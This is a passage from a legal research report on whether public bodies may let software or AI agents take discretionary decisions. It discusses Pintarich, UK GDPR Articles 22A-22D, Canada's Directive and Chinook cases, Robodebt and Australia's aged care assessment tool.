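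The majority took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was over when his decision became final. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair to Mr Pintarich, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". The court itself had asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. When he tried to, all three judges ruled that it was too late.

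Justice Kerr dissented on the main point. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the events fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Handling the request was Mr Celantano's job, and the letter looked like the answer to it. Justice Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also doubted that these cases would stay rare.

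Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reported that the High Court of Australia did not take the case further. The journal article *'It is a bad look'* takes its title from a senior tax officer's comment on the office's refusal to cancel the interest.

### What each view would mean for an agent

Suppose the council lets an agent answer hardship applications by itself, and the agent sends the resident a refusal. Nobody has reached a conclusion about her case, so under the majority's test there may be no decision. Her application would then still be undecided, and she could ask a court to make the council decide it. If the agent had awarded her £400 instead, the council might be able to disown the award, as the tax office disowned its letter. A later court could avoid these results, because the majority accepted that their test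 might not suit every issue.

On Justice Kerr's test, both letters would probably be decisions if the council routinely answered applications in this way. The resident could challenge the refusal, and the council could not disown the award just because no officer had thought about it. But the agent might still lack the power to decide, because Justice Kerr distinguished between whether a decision exists and whether it is valid. In the case before him, Mr Celantano had full authority to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr contrasted this with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which is not even an apparent decision and which the recipient can safely ignore. The legal position of an agent that nobody has lawfully authorised may be closer to the dog catcher's than to Mr Celantano's, even if its letters go out on the council's headed paper.

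Neither view binds an English court, but Justice Kerr's seems more workable for agents. The majority relied on the fact that letters rarely fail to match an officer's conclusion, but when an agent answers alone, no officer has reached a conclusion for the letter to match.

### Acts that let computers decide

Parliament can settle by statute whether software may take a decision. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows "any decision" that falls to the Secretary of State under a list of benefit laws to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The list includes the laws on universal credit, personal independence payment, jobseeker's allowance, pension credit and child support.

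The wording of section 2 covers discretionary decisions, because "any decision" does not distinguish between duties and discretions. For example, DWP "may" recover universal credit that it has overpaid, so it can choose to let someone keep the money. The power to recover comes from an Act on the list, so section 2 appears to allow a computer to make that choice. Section 2 would not cover decisions under the council's hardship scheme, because it applies only to the Secretary of State's decisions.

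It is less clear what it means to be responsible for a computer's operation. Counsel magazine's *Good decision making* points out that the section presumes human responsibility and long predates language models. An officer in 1998 could in principle have learned every rule in the program, whereas an officer today might be responsible for a model that an outside company built, hosts and updates. DWP's position, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), was that it automated rules-based processing steps and did not make automated decisions.

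Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, is more explicit. It lets the Minister arrange for computer programs, under the Minister's control, to make any decision or exercise any power that the Minister "may, or must" make or exercise under specified parts of migration law. Since "may" is the usual word for a discretion, the section covers discretionary powers. When a senator asked what authority the immigration department had for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas, the department answered that the Minister's power to issue invitations fell within the section (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012). The Act treats the program's decision as the Minister's own, which avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich*. It also reserves some powers for the Minister personally, such as replacing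 a tribunal's decision on a protection visa with a more favourable one in the public interest.

Neither section removes the duty to consider each case individually. A statute that widens the choice of who may decide does not by itself change how they must decide, so a program that applied a policy without allowing exceptions would still fetter the discretion. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, an Australian parliamentary committee warned Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, that automation might fetter discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria", and asked her to confirm that no tool would completely automate discretionary decisions.

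### Must AI remain an aid?

Sales thinks that AI may have to stay in a supporting role where no statute authorises a computer to decide. In his view, officials considering automation must first ask whether they have the legal power to decide in this way. That power may be easy to establish if a person actively decides with AI's help, but it is doubtful if nobody takes part in individual cases, even if someone monitors the system as a whole.

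A discretion makes the difficulty worse, because the person who holds it must consider individual circumstances. Some applicants will always have relevant facts that the algorithm was not trained to consider. Sales concludes that it "may be unlawful" to automate a discretion without oversight by the person who holds it, and that the rule against fettering may limit AI to tasks such as flagging concerns for an official. He also thinks AI is not yet well suited to judgements such as whether someone is "of good character". In welfare and social housing, he wants people to remain as "safety-valves" to prevent unfair results.

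Sales cites Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019) when he suggests that courts may find automated systems inappropriate for powers that need to be exercised case by case. He cites Marion Oswald's *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018) for the official's duty to consider factors that the algorithm leaves out.

Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, similarly argues that officials will find it difficult to justify following an algorithm's suggestion without further consideration unless legislation requires them to. English courts have allowed councils to use formulas to allocate disability support, partly because the formulas were "only a starting point". Williams also warns against confusing a tailored prediction with an individual decision. One cancer drug works only in patients whose cancer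 has a particular mutation, so doctors test each patient before prescribing it. A public body that predicts which people meet a criterion often cannot test each person in this way. Even a finely tailored system may therefore give people less individual attention than an official who applies a general rule but is free to depart from it.

All three articles appeared before ChatGPT, and the systems they discuss mostly follow fixed rules or calculate scores. Sales spoke much later, but his worry about rigid criteria also fits older software better than a language model. A model can respond to the resident's letter even if its instructions don't mention funerals, and it can reply with questions about when the funeral is and who else could pay. That is closer to the doctor's test than to a score. If models do this reliably, which would have to be tested by experiment, Sales's objection about rigidity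 is much weaker.

The objection from delegation would remain even if an agent could consider unusual facts. That ability may make it good at the job, but Parliament gave the job to an official. In *Barnard*, the port manager could have listened to anything the dockers wanted to tell him, and the suspensions were still void.

As the law stands, software probably cannot hold a discretion without statutory authority, however well it interprets a letter. A supporter of automation might distinguish the port manager, who could think for himself, from an agent that a council controls. But if the council controls the agent so tightly that it knows every outcome in advance, it has fixed those outcomes before hearing from anyone. If it leaves the agent free to weigh each case, the agent is exercising the judgment.

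### When an official always agrees with the agent

Keeping an official in the process helps only if the official actually decides. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland, and its planning appeal went to the Minister of Housing. His policy was to refuse such appeals unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The Minister of Agriculture objected, so the Minister of Housing refused the appeal. The High Court quashed the refusal because the wrong minister had in effect made it, a fault lawyers call dictation. The Minister of Housing could take his colleague's advice, and even agree with him nearly every time, but could not give him a veto.

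Two cinema licensing cases show how little can separate lawful reliance from dictation. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors. The court held the condition unlawful because it handed the council's decision to a body with no legal authority to make it. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court upheld a similar condition that let the council allow exceptions.

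A council that told its officers to approve whatever the agent recommended would repeat the mistake in *Lavender* in every case. If it told them to follow the recommendation normally but depart from it when they saw a reason, it would be closer to *Mills*. The case is harder when an official has no such instruction but always agrees. A perfect record of agreement proves little by itself, because the agent may have been right each time, so a court would need to know how the official worked. Sales suggests that the use of AI could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

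An official who approves two hundred drafts in a four-hour afternoon spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is long enough to read a recommendation but hardly long enough to read a letter, a bank statement and the policy as well. If the official sees only the agent's summary, and the summary leaves out the funeral, the official will see no reason to disagree. Williams adds that people tend to trust technology too much even when evidence contradicts it, so having a person in the process may not be enough.

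An official who clicks "approve" without opening the draft is in much the same position as Mr Celantano, who sent a letter he had not read. On the majority's view in *Pintarich*, the official may have made no decision. On Justice Kerr's view, there would be a decision, but the resident could ask a court to set it aside because nobody with the power to decide had considered her case.

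## What do statutes and official rules demand of automated decisions?

An official who approves two hundred drafts in an afternoon may also have a problem under data protection law. The UK GDPR, the main British statute on personal data, gives people extra rights when software takes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules as Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026 and cover businesses as well as public bodies. Australia and Canada have taken different approaches, and the law reform bodies of England and Wales and of New Zealand are reviewing whether their countries need new law.

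### Articles 22A to 22D

Under the old Article 22, an organisation could leave a significant decision about someone to software alone only if an exception applied, such as the person's explicit consent. The new rules generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR, explains in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that this lets organisations automate decisions in more circumstances than before.

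The rules apply only if a system takes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the approval or refusal of a benefit, housing support or a visa as examples of legal effects. The council's decision on a hardship payment would almost certainly be a significant decision. An answer from GOV.UK Chat about who can usually get a benefit would not be, because it decides nothing about the user.

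If an agent refused the resident's application on its own, Article 22C would require the council to:

- give her information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

The information has to concern her own case. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the draft as requiring "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", not a repeat of the privacy notice. The council would therefore have to tell her that it refused her because of the £1,400 in her account, not just that it uses software to assess applications.

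These rights mostly help people after the decision, whereas the common law requires the council to consider what they say before it refuses them. A council might comply with Article 22C even if its agent ignored every letter and an officer read only the letters of people who complained. It would still have refused everyone else without considering their reasons for an exception, and many people in hardship never complain.

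Article 22B is stricter about special category data, which includes information about a person's health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. Software alone may take a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law requires or authorises it. In the last two cases, the organisation must also show a substantial public interest of a kind that data protection law recognises.

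A council whose agent reads letters could break this rule by accident. The application form may ask only about income and savings, but an applicant might write that she fell behind with her bills because of depression. If the agent takes that into account, it is using health data. DWP could cite as its legal authority the 1998 Act that lets computers decide benefit claims, but the council has no such Act for its hardship scheme. Consent is also a weak basis when the applicant needs the money and the council controls it. The council could avoid the problem by having the agent disregard anything about health, but the agent would then ignore some of the best reasons for an exception.

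Article 22D lets ministers use regulations, approved by Parliament, to set what counts as meaningful human involvement and to add to the safeguards. They could therefore change which decisions count as solely automated without a new Act.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement?

The Articles do not define "meaningful". They only tell organisations to consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person. The ICO's draft guidance goes further. It expects the person involved to:

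- review the decision at a point when the review can really affect the outcome;
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change the outcome;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

A person must review every decision before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not, alone, count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

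An official with 72 seconds for each draft would probably fail this test, whatever their formal authority. If the council treated the resulting refusals as human decisions, it would deny the four safeguards to people entitled to them.

The draft may leave a gap for very simple software. The ICO does not regard a system as deciding anything if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. A program that rejects everyone with savings above £1,000 does something similar, so the council could argue that Article 22C does not cover it. The argument might fail, because the ICO elsewhere treats an automated assessment of benefit entitlement as covered, although that system uses profiling. If the argument succeeded, the most rigid software would have the fewest safeguards under data protection law, even though it is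 the easiest to challenge for fettering.

The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it promises to withdraw its previous guidance once the update is final. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

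The ICO is also working on rules that address agents more directly. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator asked for evidence on the security of agents, the records they keep and who is legally responsible for the data they use. The ICO will use the responses to help develop a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In a statement on 29 May, the ICO (2026) promised separate guidance on agentic AI in 2026/27.

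### A human decision can still be fettered

Suppose the agent drafts a refusal for the resident with £1,400, and a trained officer spends twenty minutes on it. The officer reads the bank statement and the letter about the funeral, understands how the agent works, and has the authority to change the result. She confirms the refusal because she believes the £1,000 limit allows no exceptions. Her involvement is probably meaningful, so Article 22C does not apply. But the council has fettered its discretion, because she never considered whether the funeral justified an exception.

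Suppose the agent handles the same application alone, accepts the funeral as a reason to depart from the policy, and pays. The decision is solely automated because no person took part, but the agent did not apply the policy too rigidly. The council may still have unlawfully delegated its decision, which is a separate fault.

The results differ because Article 22A concerns who takes a decision, while the rule against fettering concerns how the decision-maker treats the policy. A lawyer for the resident might reply that an officer who thinks the limit is absolute lacks the "discretion" that the ICO requires. But the draft guidance mainly concerns the officer's power to overrule the system, and she had that power. If the agent had miscounted the savings, she could have corrected it.

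The ICO expects the reviewer to consider the data on which the decision was based. If the agent's summary leaves out the funeral, an officer could arguably meet that standard by studying everything in the summary, even though the council would have failed to consider what the resident told it.

Public law may also require officials to find out whether the software works well. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this argument on *Tameside* (1976), a House of Lords case about a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. The Education Secretary ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed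 to answer the right question.

Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on an AI recommendation may need to know how suitable and reliable the system is. But courts mostly let public bodies decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because a rational decision needs more information in some circumstances than in others. If Huq is right, a council would need to know how often its agent misses a good reason for an exception before officers rely on its drafts.

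### Robodebt

Australia's debate about automated decisions goes back to Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The benefits agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, which an annual average could not by itself show. The government conceded this in the Federal Court case of *Amato* in November 2019. In a later class action, *Prygodicz* (2021), the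 court put the unlawful debts at A$1.7 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt resembled *Green v Daniels*, in which the department replaced the criteria in the Act with a date. It was not a case of fettering, because whether someone owes a debt is not a matter of discretion. An official who checked every debt but used the same income averaging would have made the same mistake. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automation in government.

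### Australia's drafting note and promised framework

The framework does not exist yet, but the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's Bills, has set out what it expects of new laws. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), dated 5 March, explains what departments should settle before they request a Bill. The note says that legislation must expressly authorise software to make administrative decisions under it. The note also counts recommending a decision or summarising a file as automated decision-making, but does not require express authority for those uses.

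A provision that authorises software to make a decision must also make a natural person, identified by position or title, ultimately responsible for it. This person is usually the minister or the head of the department, and the law treats the software's decision as that person's own, as Australia's Migration Act already does. The note is not entirely consistent, however, because it also lets departments nominate a public body with its own legal personality.

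The note advises departments to consult the Attorney-General's Department before seeking to automate a discretion or a judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. It warns that Senate committees will check whether a system could "act as a fetter on discretionary power". The office states that its notes are not official policy, so a claimant could not win a case by showing that a department had ignored this one.

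A recent dispute over aged care shows why authority to overrule software matters. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that sets older people's funding levels from data that human assessors collect. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the assessors could not override the tool. When people asked for a reassessment because their health had declined, the tool put many of them on a lower level of support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool. On the ICO's criteria, these decisions would be solely automated, even though a trained person had assessed each applicant.

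The Senate passed a private member's bill requiring such tools to support the assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it. While that bill awaited a vote in the lower house, the government was seeking wider powers to automate disability support. Its bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the government's bill lacked adequate safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review.

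In mid-2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop the federal framework, as one of five priorities for AI safety. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to be open about where they use automated decision-making, people would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and anyone affected would get a fast review. Chaney also criticised the government's eventual change to the aged care tool, because it allowed assessors to correct only "clearly incorrect" results. Her bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support. Neither it nor a government framework appears to have become law.

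From 10 December 2026, the 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests and for which a computer program uses personal information. It applies if the program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to making it, so agencies will have to disclose some tools that only advise officials. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions made and information used, but it need not explain why the agency refused a particular person.

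Even this general disclosure would be an improvement. iTnews reported that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed using it. None of those four made clear how they used it.

### Canada's Directive

Since 2019, Canada has regulated automated decisions across its federal government through a directive rather than a statute. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, issues this Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and the current version appears to date from June 2025. It covers systems that help officials decide as well as systems that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by having a person approve each result.

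Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system and its possible effects, and publish the results. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact | May software take the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | No, a person must take it |
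| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a person must take it |

The Directive also requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached its decision. If a department refuses someone a benefit, the explanation should be in plain language and set out the part the system played and the main factors behind the refusal. The department must also tell people how to challenge the decision. The Directive goes further than Article 22C in one respect, because it can entitle people to an explanation even when an official took the final decision.

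The levels depend on how much a decision affects people, not on whether the law gives the official a choice. A small hardship payment might be at Level II, because the department could quickly correct a mistaken refusal. The Directive would then let software decide alone, although the payment is discretionary. A decision to end someone's pension might be at Level III and need a person to make it, even if the statute left that person no discretion.

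The ordinary law on discretion still applies alongside the Directive, which requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project. A department could follow every step in the Directive and still lose in court if its system treated official guidelines as limits on the discretion the statute gives, as the immigration officer did in *Kanthasamy*.

### The reviews in England and Wales and New Zealand

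The UK has no statutory equivalent of the Canadian Directive, and the data protection rules do not settle when software may exercise a public power. The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, took on the wider question in September 2025. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes developing a coherent framework as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". The Commission notes that basic questions remain unanswered, including whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. It also thinks judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions.

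The project is due to begin with a scoping phase. The Commission will look at how far public law helps or hinders automation and identify the most important government systems and the legal barriers they face. It will then consider general solutions and work with particular departments on their systems. It might recommend a single legal framework, separate reforms for particular areas of government, or only a guide to good practice.

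The Law Commission seems to have started work on the project. Its *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) includes the project among 20 under way in April 2026, and the list of projects yet to begin in its *Upcoming Projects* does not include it. However, the publication targets for 2026-27 in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) include neither a consultation paper nor a report on the project, so it is probably still being scoped, and a consultation before April 2027 looks unlikely.

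New Zealand's review started later but has a firmer timetable. The Minister of Justice asked for it because the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use automated decision-making. Mark Hickford, president of the New Zealand Law Commission, said in its *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (21 April 2026) that agencies tend to assess the legal risks separately, which he thought could lead to poor practice in some places and excessive caution in others.

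The New Zealand Law Commission is reviewing automated decision-making and intends to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The terms of reference include systems that support an official's decision without making it, and list triage and agentic AI as examples of what the review could cover. The review will consider when automated decision-making needs authority from Parliament, and whether that authority should come from a general law or from the individual Acts that give agencies their powers. It will not advise on whether particular uses are lawful, and the government will be free to reject its recommendations.

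## Can sorting cases fetter the official who decides them?

In triage, AI software sorts applications for a discretionary decision and an official decides each one. The public body has therefore not delegated its power, and the software keeps to the supporting role that Lord Sales would allow it. But the official can hold the full power in law and still have little real chance to use it, depending largely on what the software has done to a case before the official opens it.

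### How sorting can narrow a decision

Suppose the council's agent sorts hardship applications before an officer reads them, and labels the one from the resident with £1,400 "likely ineligible". The label is accurate, because she has more than the policy allows. But it reflects only her position under the policy, and the officer also has to consider whether to depart from that policy. An officer who opens the file expecting to refuse may read her letter about the funeral as an excuse.

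An officer who sees only the agent's summary may not learn about the funeral. The facts that justify an exception are often ones the policy does not mention, so a summary built around the policy's criteria is likely to omit them.

Labels can also determine how long officers spend on a case. The council might allow fifteen minutes for an application marked "complex" and three for one marked "likely ineligible". It would then be giving the least time to people over the savings limit, who are the only applicants who need an exception to it. The shorter time seems efficient because officers will refuse most of them.

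Finally, the screen may not offer every lawful outcome. If the officer can click only "approve" or "refuse", she cannot award £150 to someone who asked for £400, although the Act allows part payment. *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review of its use of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives a similar example of fettering, in which a body with a range of options adopts a yes/no process that follows an algorithm's recommendations. A missing option is easier to prove than the effect of a misleading label, because the claimant needs only the screen and the statute, not evidence of what the officer was thinking.

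### The visa streaming tool

The best-known British example is the Home Office's visa "streaming tool", which from 2015 rated applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, the charity that challenged the tool in court, said the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities whose applications received higher risk ratings. Officials then examined those applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them more often. The charity also described a feedback loop in which refusals added to the statistics that kept a country on the list.

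An official decided each of these applications, so formally the tool only sorted them. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before the court heard the case. The claim was mainly about race discrimination, so a judgment might have contained little about fettering.

### Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has considered this question in several cases about a tool called Chinook. *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing by Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes it as a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from the department's case system in a more convenient layout. Chinook is not AI, has no built-in algorithm for making decisions and does not recommend them. Officers can also enter keywords that alert colleagues to a trend or to an application that may need a quick answer, such as one from a wedding guest. In a sample study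 in December 2020, the department found that Chinook made its overseas offices 18–30% more efficient. It attributes the gain to less waiting for slow systems and denies that officers review applications less thoroughly.

Applicants have found it hard to challenge immigration decisions over the use of Chinook. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that the department had used AI, through Chinook, to refuse him a work permit. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant objected that Chinook could extract information and generate notes faster than a traditional review. He lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer miss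 anything important.

Two other applicants won in 2023 by attacking the officers' reasons. The notes in *Safarian*, a study permit case, consisted largely of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not object to stock phrases as such, but a court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts and why the officer reached the conclusion. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi*, the applicant had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail, and the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond. Justice Grammond did not find that Chinook had caused the error, but he warned that if a tool gives an officer a truncated view of an application, the decision may be unreasonable.

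Of the cases, the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) deals most fully with fettering. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She was admitted to a master's course in management in Canada, which she said would help her set up a successful workshop. Her son would come with her and her spouse would stay in Iran. The officer refused the study permit, doubting that the course was a logical step in her career and that she would go home afterwards. The notes recorded that Chinook had helped to process the file. One Chinook module arranges applicants' details in columns, and another provides ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

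Ms Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They noted that the officer had not produced the user manuals and that her affidavit resembled another officer's, and they estimated that she could have spent little time on the file. Justice Battista called the argument speculative. He found no reasonable connection between the missing manuals and whether the officer could decide independently, and he said a lawyer might have chosen the similar wording. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. He also refused the lawyers' request to drop, in cases involving Chinook, the usual presumption that an official has considered all the evidence.

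Ms Mehrara still won, because the officer had not explained why travelling with her son, while leaving her spouse behind, gave her less reason to return, or why her detailed study plan was unconvincing. The judge sent the application to a different officer. He added that the presumption should not be hard to overcome where the evidence is important, because a court can see from the reasons whether the officer dealt with it. An applicant can therefore defeat a refusal without proving anything about a sorting tool that may have influenced it, provided that the official gave reasons and they ignore something important.

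The failure of the fettering argument should give a council little reassurance, because Justice Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", does not rework or characterise the applicant's evidence. An agent that summarises the resident's letter reworks her evidence, and one that labels her "likely ineligible" characterises it.

He also left open what would happen if a tool gave an officer grounds for suspicion. The immigration department has a separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches new applications for patterns that its algorithms have found in past cases with bad outcomes, such as fraud. A specialist officer decides whether to investigate a match and passes the results to the officer handling the application. Risk indicators based on these patterns can also appear in Chinook. The judge accepted that problematic indicators could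 raise concerns about bias or improper considerations, although there was evidence of a firewall and a check for bias between the two tools. He did not have to decide the point because Ms Mehrara's file had no risk indicator. The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were.

The department deletes the material that Chinook generates every day, and the judge thought this might not be best practice. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reads the case as a sign that courts will seldom order a government to disclose how such a tool works unless something in the reasons suggests that the tool affected the decision. It recommends that critics pursue access-to-information requests and statutory reform instead.

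### Canada's triage models

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) also uses machine learning to sort applications, in systems it describes as independent of Chinook. According to its published descriptions, the models for visitor visas learn from past decisions and sort new applications by complexity. The software can find applicants in the simplest group eligible without an officer, but an officer still checks for other bars to entry, such as a criminal record. The software cannot refuse anyone, and officers assess the remaining applications themselves.

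No court appears to have ruled on these models. The survey by Karas and Asadi, published in July 2026, still ends with *Mehrara*. An applicant in one of the slower groups would face the same difficulty as Ms Mehrara in showing that the sorting affected what the officer did. An argument about the past decisions used to train the model might be more promising. If officers applied a guideline too rigidly, as the immigration officer did in *Kanthasamy*, the model could learn to classify applicants like those they wrongly refused as difficult cases, which officers would then examine most closely.

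### When the law itself removes the choice

Assessors cannot override the funding level set by Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care, so it seems at first to be a much clearer case of fettering. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance issued in May 2025 had let assessors accept or adjust the result. That changed in November, when a new Aged Care Act took effect.

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes the talking points that officials used to explain the change. The change required assessors recommending continuing support at home to accept the tool's result. The software still had an override button, but the department restricted it to other services, such as short-term and residential care, and planned to monitor its use. Officials also prepared an answer to a question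 that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

The department argued that the law left assessors no choice, and it seems to be largely right. The Act requires officials to use the criteria that the minister prescribes in rules. Section 81-10 of the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) uses two scores to assign each person to a class. The first measures how independently the person can function, and the second measures how far their needs are already being met. Someone who scores 32 on the first and 20 on the second belongs in class 2, or in class 3 if they have "significant compounding factors", which can include poor cognition, incontinence or their carer's circumstances. Even if the result seems wrong, the section does not let an assessor choose a different class.

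An official cannot fetter a discretion that the law has not given them. An older person could still argue that the assessor scored her wrongly, or that the minister had no power to make the rules. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, has defended the system by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors record. That is true, but the system confines assessors' judgement to the scores. An assessor who believes that a woman needs class 4 cannot recommend it if her answers produce class 3.

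The algorithm's regression equations for the compounding factors may be easier to challenge. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that the rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not these equations. The equations can move a person up or down a class, so a claimant might ask what legal authority there is for using them.

The evidence for removing the assessors' override was also weaker than the talking points implied. Officials told assessment organisations that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed the data from that trial, but mainly to see whether it could support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not include assessing whether the system would perform well enough to justify removing the human decision-maker.

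The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably, and accepted that assessors had no legal authority to replace its results. The investigation did not test how often the results were clinically wrong. The Ombudsman recommended a new law to let officials substitute their own decision where a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The government plans a narrower change, a review route for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to allow overrides.

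In an earlier investigation, the Ombudsman examined a system that removed discretion the law gave officials. Australian job seekers can lose their benefits if they do not complete required activities. A 2022 amendment gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that nobody had updated the largely automated system to match. The system cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, and the agencies accepted all seven of its recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

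In both systems the software produces a result that no official changes, so only the legislation shows which one is unlawful. The same will be true of Australia's disability insurance scheme, where the government is introducing automated tools to determine who gets support and how much, according to Kate Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Officials who follow a score will not be fettering their discretion if the final law makes the score decisive, but an instruction always to accept it would be unlawful if the law only requires them to take it into account.

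A British council cannot do what the Australian minister did, because it cannot amend the Act that gives it a discretion. If it ordered its officers always to accept the agent's result, it would still repeat the mistake in *Lavender*.

### How far do people follow the software?

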